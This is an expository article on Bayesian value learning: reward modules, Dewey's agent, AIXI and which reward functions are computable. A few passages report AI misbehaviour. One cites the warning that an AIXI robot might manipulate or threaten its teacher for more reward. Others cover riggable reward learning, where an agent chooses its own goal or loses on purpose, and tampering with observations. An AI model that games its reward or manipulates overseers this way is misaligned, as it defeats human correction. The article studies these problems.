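# Computable Reward Modules and the Role of Computability in Bayesian Value Learning

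## Reward modules and how a Bayesian agent learns them

A Bayesian value learner is an idealised agent that starts out unsure what is worth pursuing. Its designer gives it a list of candidate goals and a starting weight for each. The agent updates the weights as evidence comes in, and it chooses the action that does best on the weighted average of the goals. The idea comes from theory about how an agent with unlimited computing power ought to behave. Much of that theory considers only hypotheses that a computer program could calculate. Under that restriction, every goal on a value learner's list must be computable, and the agent can never come to value anything that is not on the list.

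### Histories and reward modules

In each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of these actions and observations. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) assumes finite sets of actions and observations and an interaction of exactly *n* turns, so a complete history is a string a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are four complete histories for a one-turn interaction and about a million for a ten-turn one. Other authors allow infinite histories.

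A reward module is a function that takes a history and returns a single number for how good that course of events was. The term is uncommon. Armstrong and colleagues write "reward function" and mention "return function" as another name, and decision theorists usually write "utility function". But "module" rightly suggests a replaceable part, because an agent that keeps its beliefs about the world and its method of planning will pursue something else if it is given a different module.

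Reward modules can do more than add up points. If the environment gives a score each turn, one module returns the sum of the scores, with later ones counting for less. Another returns 1 if a certain observation ever occurs and 0 otherwise, and a third depends on the order in which two events happened. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that decision theory should allow as wide a class of such functions as possible. They also face the problem of how to value a truncated history if the interaction can end early.

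People mostly care about the world, though, rather than an agent's record of it. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, therefore convert a person's true utility function, defined on the states the world passes through, into a function of histories. They give each history the expected utility of the states that might underlie it. The agent never sees the states directly, so it can only work with a function of histories. The drawback is that the expectation uses the environment's true probabilities, which the agent does not know either.

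### Weights and evidence

The hypothesis class is the set of reward modules that the learner gives any weight at all. Each module *R* in it has a prior P(R), its weight before any evidence. Each also has a likelihood P(h | R), the probability of the history *h* if *R* is the right module (when the history includes the agent's own actions, this means the probability of the observations given those actions). Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

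$$P(R \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(h \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The denominator adds up the same product over every module in the class, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one.

For example, an agent that looks after someone's garden might consider three reward modules. Harvest scores a history by the vegetables it yields, Wildlife by the birds and insects that settle in, and Lawn by the state of the grass. The owner has exactly one of these modules, but the agent doesn't know which. It sees her spend an afternoon digging compost into the vegetable bed. She would do this with probability 0.9 if her module were Harvest, 0.5 if it were Wildlife, and 0.1 if it were Lawn.

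| Module | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.75 |
| Wildlife | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| Lawn | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives the last column. A second such Saturday, independent of the first, would move the weights to roughly 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01.

The likelihoods in the table are made up. A real learner needs a model of how people with given values behave. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), for instance, the probability that a human makes a choice rises exponentially with the reward it brings. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour.

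Under any model, if two modules give every observation the same likelihood, the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value whatever the evidence. A module with prior zero also keeps posterior zero. If the owner wants a quiet place to read and the gardener gives that possibility prior zero, it will never find out, however long it watches her. It will go on dividing its confidence among vegetables, birds and grass. Realisability rules this case out by requiring that the true module be in the class and have positive prior weight.

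### Dewey's value learner

A posterior over modules is not yet a way of choosing actions. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, supplied one. His starting point was a complaint about reinforcement learning, the standard method of training an agent by sending it rewards: such an agent has the goal of maximising expected reward, and people do not have that goal. He proposed agents that could learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided the designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. With *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action the agent could take now and *h′* for a complete history that might follow, the agent picks the action that maximises

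$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h')\, R(h')$$

R(h′) is the score that one candidate module gives to a complete history *h′*, and P(R | h′) is the weight that module would have after that history. The inner sum is therefore the weighted average score of *h′* across all candidates. P(h′ | h, a) is the probability that the complete history will be *h′*, including the agent's own later actions, if the agent does *a* now. The outer sum uses these probabilities to average the scores over all possible complete histories.

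Back in the garden, the agent has two options for Sunday. It can dig up half the lawn for new vegetable beds, or it can plant currant bushes around the edge. Suppose each option leads to one known history that holds no further evidence about the owner. Harvest gives the beds 10, Wildlife gives them 4 and Lawn gives them 0. For the currants the scores are 6, 7 and 8. The expected values, using unrounded posteriors, are

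- beds: 0.75 × 10 + 0.208 × 4 + 0.042 × 0 ≈ 8.33
- currants: 0.75 × 6 + 0.208 × 7 + 0.042 × 8 ≈ 6.29

so the agent digs. On Friday, with only the priors to go on, it would have planted currants (6.75 against 6.00). The currants are a decent compromise when the agent knows little, and the compost made them the worse bet.

These sums assume that a point of Harvest is the same size as a point of Lawn. Multiplying every Lawn score by twenty leaves Lawn's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but the currants then score higher, 12.63 to 8.33. Bayes' rule doesn't set the scale, so the designer has to set it when writing the modules.

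The formula uses P(R | h′), the weights at the end of a possible future, rather than P(R | h), the current weights. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum essay, explains that the agent judges each possible future by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future happened. This gives the agent a reason to gather information. Suppose the gardener could ask the owner what she wants before doing anything else, lose nothing by asking, and get a truthful answer. It would then dig beds if she says Harvest and plant currants otherwise, for an expected value of 0.75 × 10 + 0.208 × 7 + 0.042 × 8 ≈ 9.29. The gardener asks because this is higher than the 8.33 it expects without asking.

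The formula allows any rule for P(R | h′). *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines reward learning as any such rule, a map from histories to distributions over rewards, and treats a prior as something only some learning algorithms have. If the rule is badly chosen, the agent can do well by steering what it "learns".

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because they assume banking is the easier career to succeed in. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", Dewey's formula assigns a value of 10 to asking the mother and 1 to asking the father, so the child asks the mother. The child has learned nothing, because it picked its own goal by picking whom to ask. Armstrong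 and colleagues call such a process riggable.

They solve this by making the right reward function a fact about the environment, which the history can reveal but not change. They call such a process uninfluenceable. If the parents are certain to agree, with even odds on either answer, then asking either one has a value of 5.5 and tells the child which world it lives in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, meaning that the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with.

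The converse can fail, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent may reverse its reward function so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so nothing is rigged in expectation, but the agent should reverse its reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

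The garden example is on the safe side of this line because the owner has one of the three modules whatever the agent does, and the compost is only evidence about which one. But that safety comes from how the example sets up the posterior. Dewey's formula could also be applied to the child's rule.

### AIXI, where the reward is part of what the agent sees

Dewey's agent is related to AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which is the best-known idealised agent in this literature. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which are finite strings of symbols that specify what a machine should do. A universal machine is one that can run every program. The same task may take a longer program on one universal machine than on another, but any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter program of fixed size (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

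Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line. In turn *k* of a life of *m* turns, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *U* is a universal machine, and *q* is a program that acts as the environment, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum runs over every program whose output matches the history in question. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket contains the total future reward. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans. It takes the best action on each of its turns and averages over the environment's possible responses. AIXI learns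 by discarding a program as soon as its output disagrees with what has happened.

AIXI and Dewey's agent differ in how they treat the reward, *r*. AIXI receives its reward as a number alongside each observation. It does not know in advance what will earn reward, and in that sense it is uncertain about its task. Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as dynamics together with a reward function, and AIXI updates its beliefs about both at once. All of that uncertainty is about what the environment will send next. Once a turn is over, AIXI knows how good it was because the reward is on record. Dewey's agent can observe its entire history and still not know how good that history was. The gardener, for example, may finish the season with a quarter of its confidence on the wrong modules.

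An agent built like AIXI also has a strong incentive to pursue the reward signal itself. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, writes that an AIXI-driven robot let loose in society might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

Dewey's agent and AIXI are closely related mathematically. Dewey's inner sum, the average score of *h′* over all candidate modules, assigns one number to each complete history, so it is itself a reward module. For a finite list of modules, an agent that is uncertain about its values therefore behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed, rather complicated utility function on histories. AIXI is the special case in which that function adds up the rewards recorded in the history. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, so their theory also covers Dewey's agent. The fixed function still represents the agent's uncertainty, through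 the list of modules and the weights that the designer built into it.

### Where the list comes from

AIXI takes its possible environments from the set of all programs, so nobody has to list them by hand. One could try to do the same for values by admitting every reward module that some program computes. A function is computable if some program halts on every input and returns the correct output or, when the outputs are real numbers, an approximation to any requested precision.

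The set of programs is countable, meaning that its members can be listed so that each has only finitely many others before it. One such list orders programs from shortest to longest and sorts those of equal length alphabetically. Every computable module has at least one program in this list, so the computable modules are countable too.

The set of all reward modules is uncountable, even for very small problems. The child who asks one parent one question faces four possible histories, so a reward function there is a list of four real numbers. Real numbers can't all be put in a numbered list, so any countable class leaves out most of these functions. Everitt and Hutter use only countable classes and think they lose little by it. They give the example of a neural network, whose parameters are real numbers. Its behaviour usually varies continuously with those parameters, so networks with rational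 parameters can approximate the others as closely as one likes. A countable class also allows priors like AIXI's, which give every program some weight and longer programs less.

The gardener had three modules because its designer wrote down three, and it started with half its weight on Harvest because the designer thought vegetables likely. If the designer had put 0.9 on Lawn and 0.05 on each of the others, the same evidence from Saturday's compost would have left Lawn in the lead with 0.56, and the agent would have planted currants. This leaves open which functions belong on the list and who sets their weights.

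## Which reward functions count as computable

Whether a reward module is computable depends on its types of input and output. The input history can be finite or infinite, and the reward can be a fraction or a real number with infinitely many digits. For example, average reward is computable on finite histories but not on infinite ones.

### Finite histories

In the simplest case, the history is a finite string and the reward is a rational number. The reward function is then computable if a single program can read any possible history, print the correct reward as a fraction, and halt.

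If all histories have the same fixed length, every module with rational rewards passes this test. For the ten-turn interaction, a program can contain a table listing the reward for each of the million or so histories, even if the rewards were chosen at random. Computability can exclude rational-valued modules only when histories can be of any length, because a program can't contain an infinite table and needs a rule instead.

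Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which he thinks are adequate for a finite universe and avoid the technical problems of infinite sets. On that view, computability excludes very little. But the lookup table for a hundred turns has about 10⁶⁰ rows, too many to write down, so the length of a module's program matters even in a finite world.

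### Rewards that are real numbers

No program can print all the digits of √2 and then halt. For real-valued rewards, the program therefore receives a whole number *n* along with the history *h*, and it must halt with a fraction qₙ that satisfies

$$|R(h) - q_n| \le 2^{-n}$$

With *n* = 10, the answer is within about a thousandth of the true reward. Each reward has to be a number that a program can approximate this way. Most real numbers are not, so even a module defined on a few histories can be uncomputable.

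Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use a stricter definition, calling a function R computable if a program can decide whether R(*h*) is greater than *q* for every history *h* and every fraction *q*. Wyeth and Hutter call a function "estimable" if a program can approximate it from both sides, or equivalently, to any requested precision.

Some modules meet one definition but not the other. Observations are symbols, so the observations in a history can spell out a program. Let a module return 2⁻ᵗ if that program halts after *t* steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for *n* steps is enough to estimate the reward to within 2⁻ⁿ. If the program has halted by then, the reward is known exactly; otherwise the reward is below 2⁻ⁿ, so 0 is a close enough estimate. But no program can decide, for every history, whether the reward is greater than 0. It would have to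 decide whether any given program ever halts, which is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Approximation to any requested precision is the usual standard in computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies computation with real numbers.

### Approximation without a known error

Some modules fail that standard, but a program can still converge to the right reward. Suppose a module returns 1 if the program written in the history halts, and 0 otherwise. A second program can guess 0, run the first, and change its guess to 1 if the first halts. Once the guess is 1 it never changes, but a guess of 0 can still be wrong even after a billion steps.

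This halting module is lower semicomputable. A module R is lower semicomputable if there is a program that takes a history *h* and a number of rounds *k* and outputs guesses that never decrease as *k* grows and that converge to R(h). Each guess is a lower bound on the true reward, but the size of the gap is unknown.

For a limit computable module, the guesses only have to converge. They may rise and fall along the way, and nothing indicates when they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare a program that produces such guesses to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. They also hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable. Anything above that level needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers the halting problem, so it couldn't guide practical work.

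Every computable module is lower semicomputable. Subtracting 2⁻ⁿ from each approximation qₙ gives an underestimate, and the largest underestimate so far climbs towards R(h). Every lower semicomputable module is also limit computable, because its guesses converge. Neither step works in reverse:

- The halting module is lower semicomputable but not computable. If a program could calculate its reward to within a quarter, that program would solve the halting problem.
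- Now swap the rewards, so that a history gets 1 if its program runs forever and 0 if it halts. This module is limit computable, since a program can guess 1 and switch to 0 if the text halts. It is not lower semicomputable. If it were, a guess above 0 would eventually appear for every program that runs forever, and together with simply running the text this would again solve the halting problem.

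Negating a lower semicomputable module gives an upper semicomputable one, which may not be lower semicomputable. A hypothesis class of all lower semicomputable modules can therefore contain a liking for something but omit the matching dislike. Computable and limit computable modules don't have this problem, because their approximations may move up or down, so reversing the sign of every approximation gives a module in the same class.

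Leike and Hutter use an example from prediction to separate levels of computability. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives a string the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits, prints something that starts with that string. As a reward module, it would give higher reward to more regular histories. A program can approximate the prior by searching for inputs that make the machine print the string and adding up their probabilities. The total only rises, but more inputs may always turn up, so the prior is lower semicomputable but not computable. A normalised version rescales the prior so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. This requires dividing by a sum that is also still rising, so the estimate can rise or fall. The normalised prior is limit computable, but no program approximates it from below or from above.

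### Infinite histories

The reward of an agent with no fixed lifespan may depend on its entire infinite history, which no program can finish reading. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) put the history on an infinite input tape. Given a precision *n*, the program reads a finite part of the tape and halts with an answer within 2⁻ⁿ of the true reward.

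A discounted sum of rewards passes easily. Suppose each turn's reward is between 0 and 1 and each turn counts for 0.9 times as much as the turn before. Everything after turn *H* is then worth at most

$$0.9^H + 0.9^{H+1} + \cdots = \frac{0.9^H}{1-0.9} = 10 \times 0.9^H$$

For *H* = 66 this is just under 0.01, so a program can compute the total to within 0.01 by adding up the first 66 discounted rewards.

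All computable modules on infinite histories have something like this cut-off. Suppose the program has to answer to within 2⁻ⁿ for a history *h*, and it halts after reading the first *H* turns. Let *h′* be any other history with the same first *H* turns. On *h′* the program reads the same symbols, goes through the same steps and prints the same qₙ. Both rewards are within 2⁻ⁿ of that answer, so

$$|R(h) - R(h')| \le |R(h) - q_n| + |q_n - R(h')| \le 2 \times 2^{-n}$$

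Since *n* can be arbitrarily large, for any margin, however small, every history reaches a point after which nothing that happens can change the reward by more than that margin. A function on infinite histories with this property is continuous, and the property follows just from the requirement that the program halt.

So far *H* may differ from one history to the next. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a single *H* works for all histories at a given precision. Suppose instead that, for some precision, there were arbitrarily long openings that the program would read past the end of. Only finitely many first turns are possible, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long openings of this kind. The same is true of at least one second turn after it, and so on. Following these turns produces an infinite history on which the program reads forever, which contradicts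 the assumption that it halts on every history. Yang and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding *H*. The procedure runs the program on every opening of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and stops at the first length where the program would not read past the end of any opening.

The module must then also be bounded. When *n* = 0, the program's answers only have to be within 1 of the true rewards. The program reads at most *H* turns, and there are only finitely many openings of that length, so it can give only finitely many answers. Every reward therefore lies between the smallest answer minus 1 and the largest answer plus 1. This argument fails if there are infinitely many possible openings. For example, if an observation could be any whole number, a module that returned the first observation as its reward would be computable but unbounded.

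More computing power does not remove the continuity requirement. A machine with a halting oracle still has to answer after reading finitely many turns, and *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* lists oracles among the straightforward extensions that fail to make discontinuous functions computable. Conversely, *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states that every continuous function is computable with some oracle. A module on infinite histories can therefore be uncomputable because its reward depends on the endless tail of the history, in which case no oracle helps, or because its reward depends on facts that no program can work out, which the right oracle would supply.

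If a module returns 1 when a certain observation ever occurs, its reward can depend on events arbitrarily late in the history. Suppose the owner of the garden wants to see a kingfisher. However many turns pass without one, the reward could still be either 0 or 1, so the module is not continuous. It is lower semicomputable, because a program can output 0 until a kingfisher appears and 1 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter note that lower semicomputability guarantees only half of continuity. If two histories agree for long enough, the second's reward cannot be much lower than the first's, but it can be much higher.

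Yang and colleagues discuss a logic for describing tasks in which "eventually" can expire. Suppose the wish for a kingfisher has a 1% chance of expiring on every turn, and the reward is the probability that it has not expired when the bird arrives. The reward for a kingfisher that arrives after *t* turns is then 0.99ᵗ. This module is computable, and the first 459 turns are enough to calculate the reward to within a hundredth. However, the wish is no longer the same as one that never expires, because a kingfisher that arrives after a thousand turns now brings almost no reward.

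Long-run average reward is further from computable than the plain kingfisher module. The average over an infinite history does not depend on any finite opening, so every opening can still lead to an average of 0 or of 1. The module is therefore discontinuous at every history. It also isn't lower semicomputable, because no opening guarantees an average above 0.

The running average settles on the right value whenever a long-run average exists. On some histories none exists, because the running average swings back and forth forever. Assigning other values to those histories cannot produce a limit computable module. Suppose a program's guesses settled on every history and were right wherever the average exists. We can give it rewards of 1 until its guess rises above two thirds, which must happen because a history that continued with 1s would have an average of 1. We can then give it 0s until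 the guess falls below one third, then 1s again, and so on. On this history the guesses never settle, which contradicts the assumption.

### Hidden states of a world model

The owner wants kingfishers in the garden, and a camera image of a kingfisher is only evidence that one is there. Hibbard proposes model-based utility functions for such preferences. The agent builds a model of the environment from its history, and the utility function scores the model's states, including states the agent never observes. He argues that this avoids self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations to make things look good.

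For a model with finitely many possible sequences of hidden states *z*, this gives a function of finite histories:

$$R(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z)$$

Here u(h, z) is the score of the hidden states and P(z | h) is their probability according to the model. Suppose the camera shows no kingfisher today, but the model gives a 0.3 chance that one visited the far end of the pond. A module that gives 1 for a visit then returns 0.3. Everitt and Hutter convert a utility function on states in the same way, except that they use the environment's true probabilities, while Hibbard's agent uses its own. When the scores and the model's probabilities are computable, R(h) is a finite sum of computable terms, so it is also computable.

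*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) goes further and makes the world's own program *q* an input, because *q* and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. A module U(q, a) can run *q* on the actions *a* and inspect whatever *q* calculates, whether or not the agent ever observes it. Some programs get stuck and never reach their second turn, so a module that waits for that turn needs a rule for such worlds to avoid waiting forever.

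The agent doesn't know *q*. To score a history, it has to average over all programs that would have produced that history, with the same weights as in AIXI:

$$R(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, a)}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

A search finds the fitting programs one after another, but we can never be sure that it has found them all. Both sums keep growing, and their ratio can move up or down, as with Solomonoff's normalised prior. If *U* is computable and bounded, R(h) is limit computable, but no stronger form of computability is guaranteed. The same preference can therefore be computable as a function of the world's program but only limit computable as a function of what the agent sees.

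### The test cases side by side

| Module | Histories | Computable | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of rewards | infinite | yes | yes | yes |
| Kingfisher, with a wish that can expire | infinite | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 if a kingfisher ever appears | infinite | no (discontinuous) | yes | yes |
| 1 if the history contains a halting program | finite | no (halting problem) | yes | yes |
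| 1 if that program runs forever | finite | no (halting problem) | no | yes |
| Computable score averaged over all world programs | finite | not in general | not in general | yes |
| Long-run average reward | infinite | no (discontinuous) | no | only where the average exists |

The entry for the discounted sum assumes that the discount factor is a computable number. If the interaction ends at a known turn, the kingfisher module and the average both become computable, since a program can read to the end and count. The two halting modules stay uncomputable even on finite histories, if there is no bound on their length, because computing the reward requires deciding whether a program halts.

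### Properties that are easy to confuse with computability

A computable module can be too slow to run in practice. Leike and Hutter mention that, with unlimited computation, one could play perfect chess by searching the whole game tree. A module that returns 1 if the last position in a history is a win for White under perfect play is therefore computable, even though no existing computer could finish the search from the opening position.

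A computable module can also depend on what happened before the current state. Yang and colleagues prove that reward machines are computable. A reward machine has finitely many internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives a reward for each move, so it can reward reaching a goal only if the agent has not walked through fire on the way. Conversely, a module that depends only on the current state can be uncomputable. For example, if the current state is a number and the reward is 1 when the program with that number halts, no program computes the module.

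A computable module is guaranteed to be bounded only when histories are infinite and there are finitely many actions and observations. On finite histories of any length, a module that counts turns is computable but unbounded, and the halting module is uncomputable even though its values stay between 0 and 1. The difference matters when an agent calculates expected utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves, under some further assumptions, that if an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

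A computable module also doesn't guarantee a computable optimal policy, because two actions may have exactly equal values and approximating those values may never reveal the tie. Conversely, the reward from an uncomputable module can be easy to maximize. Yang and colleagues describe a module that returns 0 for one infinite history, in which the runs of one symbol keep getting longer, and 1 for every other history. A process with finitely many states has zero probability of producing that history, so every finite-memory policy is optimal in a finite-state environment.

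### Programs that may never halt

A program defines a computable module only if it halts on every history and at every requested precision. In the earlier example of the kingfisher with the expiring wish, one program scans the history until it finds a kingfisher and then prints 0.99ᵗ exactly, but it scans forever if no kingfisher comes. Another program stops scanning at a cut-off set by the requested precision, such as 459 turns for two decimal places. The module is computable because this second program exists, even though the first may never halt.

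The distinction matters in practice for a value learner because Dewey's formula averages R(h′) over all the candidate modules. If the program for one candidate never returns a number, the agent never finishes computing the average, even if that candidate has a weight of only 0.04.

The designer can't filter out the programs that might run forever by testing each one. Wyeth and Hutter face the same obstacle with programs that make predictions, since no algorithm determines which of them compute proper probability distributions. No program can list exactly the programs that always halt, either, so a prior over all computable modules has to be defined without such a list.

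## How computability makes a prior possible

A prior has to divide a total weight of one among the candidate modules. At most ten modules can have a weight of 1/10 or more, and in general at most *n* can have 1/*n* or more. Every positive weight is at least 1/*n* for some *n*, so we can number all the modules with positive weight by going through *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding any new ones at each step. A prior can therefore give positive weight to at most countably many modules. The child who asks one parent one question already faces uncountably many reward functions, so any prior over all of them must give most of them zero weight.

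A designer could instead spread the weight smoothly, for example by drawing each of the child's four rewards uniformly from between 0 and 1. Regions of reward functions then have positive probability, but each individual function has probability zero, so realisability fails whichever one is right. Gaussian processes are priors of this kind and need other guarantees. There are only countably many computable modules, so a prior can give every one of them positive probability.

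### Weights from program length

AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). The same rule can work for reward modules, but it requires restricting which strings count as programs. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The standard remedy is a machine whose programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes this assumption when he defines Kolmogorov complexity. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that

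$$\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1$$

Take the programs 010, 10110 and 11100101, which have 3, 5 and 8 bits. None of them is the beginning of another, and their weights add up to

$$\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{32}+\frac{1}{256} = \frac{41}{256} \approx 0.16$$

We can use coin tosses to see why the total can never exceed one. If we toss a fair coin and write down the results as bits, the probability that they start with 010 is 1/8, the probability that they start with 10110 is 1/32, and so on. The tosses can't start with two of the programs at once, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so they add up to at most one, even if there are infinitely many programs.

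If the weights sum to less than one, they form a semimeasure. This does not change how the agent ranks actions, because dividing every weight by the total would multiply every action's expected value by the same factor.

If the three programs computed Harvest, Wildlife and Lawn and there were no others, their weights, rescaled to sum to 1, would be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Real programs for such goals would be far longer, but the rescaled weights depend only on the differences in length, so adding a thousand bits to each program would leave them unchanged.

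### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Every module has many programs, since a programmer can always add an instruction that does nothing. The Kolmogorov complexity K(R) is the length of the shortest one. The universal prior on modules adds up the weights of all the programs for a module:

$$w(R) = \sum_{p \text{ computes } R} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(R)}$$

Some authors use 2^(−K) itself as the weight. This choice makes little difference in sequence prediction, where the hypotheses are sources of data. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that a mixture with weights 2^(−K) agrees with Solomonoff's coin-tossing prior up to a constant factor.

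No program can calculate K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for its job, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time before they either give an answer or turn out to be stuck. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) praises K as a universal measure of complexity but calls its incomputability the major drawback.

The main attraction of the universal prior is a property called dominance. Let *v* be any other prior over programs, and suppose that some program can approximate the weights in *v* from below. Then there is a constant *c* > 0 such that, for every module *R*,

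$$w(R) \ge c\, v(R)$$

The constant is roughly 2^(−K(v)). A program for *R* can describe *v* and then pick out *R* with a code that gives short names to modules with high weight under *v*. The description takes about K(v) bits and the name takes about log₂(1/v(R)) bits, so the program gives *R* a weight of about 2^(−K(v)) × v(R). Leike states the corresponding result for prediction, that Solomonoff's prior dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

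So a designer who uses the universal prior instead of a well-informed one loses at most a fixed factor. If the better prior takes 20 bits to describe, the factor is about a million. Each Saturday that the owner digs in compost multiplies the odds of Harvest against Wildlife by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so about 24 such Saturdays would make up for a factor of a million.

### Why positive weight is not enough

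Consider again the ten-turn interaction with two actions and two observations, which has 1,048,576 possible histories. Let a separate coin toss decide whether each history has a reward of 0 or 1. There are finitely many such modules and each has positive weight, so if the true module is one of them, realisability holds. But the agent can't generalise at all. When it learns that R(h) = 1, half of the modules drop out, and half of those that remain still assign a reward of 1 to any other history *h′*:

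$$P(R(h')=1 \mid R(h)=1) = P(R(h')=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Even after learning the rewards of a million of the 1,048,576 histories, the agent would put even odds on the reward of each of the other 48,576. A gardener with this prior could watch the owner enjoy ripe tomatoes all July and still have no idea whether the owner would enjoy them in August.

Under the universal prior, what the agent learns about the rewards of some histories is evidence about the rewards of others, because a short program has to apply the same rule to many histories. Suppose a 60-bit program fits the 200 rewards the agent knows so far. A program that follows the same rule but reverses the reward for one further history also has to specify that history, which typically takes about 20 bits, plus a few bits for the instruction to reverse the reward. It therefore has about a millionth of the plain rule's weight, or less.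 An exception takes fewer bits if its history has a simple description, such as the history in which every action and observation is 0.

This helps only if the true module has a program much shorter than a full table of rewards. If the owner's values were as random as a million coin tosses, the shortest program would be a table of about a million bits, and the agent would have to learn almost every entry separately.

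### No program lists exactly the always-halting programs

Building a learner with the universal prior would require a list of the always-halting programs. Suppose some program prints such a list, p₁, p₂, p₃, …, containing every always-halting program and nothing else. Let h₁, h₂, h₃, … be the histories, ordered from shortest to longest. To define a module D that disagrees with every program on the list, let D(hₙ) be 0 if pₙ returns 1 on hₙ, and 1 otherwise.

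| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| p₂ | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| p₃ | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program can compute D. Given a history, it finds the history's number *n*, goes through the list to the *n*-th program, runs that program on hₙ and reverses the answer. Each step finishes, so the program for D always halts and must be on the list, say as p_k. But D and p_k give different rewards to h_k, which is a contradiction, so the list can't exist. For real-valued rewards, estimating the *n*-th program's reward to within a quarter is enough to choose a different value for D.

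The argument needs histories of unlimited length, because with a fixed length there are finitely many histories, and a program can list all the lookup tables with rational entries.

Leike, crediting Shane Legg, applies the same trick to predictors. For any prediction method, he builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. If the method is computable, the sequence is too, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

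A related difficulty arises when the world contains the agent's own predictions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) put a Solomonoff prior on whole universes that include the agent. They call it challenging to ensure that the true universe has positive weight. Their solution uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

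A prior restricted to programs that always halt exists mathematically, since each program either always halts or doesn't, but it is very far from computable. Even with a halting oracle, we would have to check infinitely many histories to confirm that a program belongs in the class. Leike proves a similar result about prediction. Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable, but if we remove the programs that eventually stop producing output, what remains is not even limit computable, at least on some universal machines.

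### What to do about programs that never answer

The designer can admit every program and choose a **default reward** for the cases in which a program never returns one. The resulting class includes every computable module, but also some that are not computable, because the agent can't tell a slow program from one that will never return a reward. The agent can assume the default and correct it if the program returns a reward, so every module in the class is limit computable.

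The default can affect what the agent does. Suppose a candidate with weight 0.2 gives −3 to digging vegetable beds but never halts on histories with currants. If the default is 0, this candidate favours the currants by 0.6 only because its program doesn't halt. Wyeth and Hutter describe earlier work with a similar result about environments. That work treated the probability missing from a semimeasure as the chance of death, meaning a state where the reward is zero forever. Agents whose rewards are all negative then behave suicidally, because zero is the best they can get.

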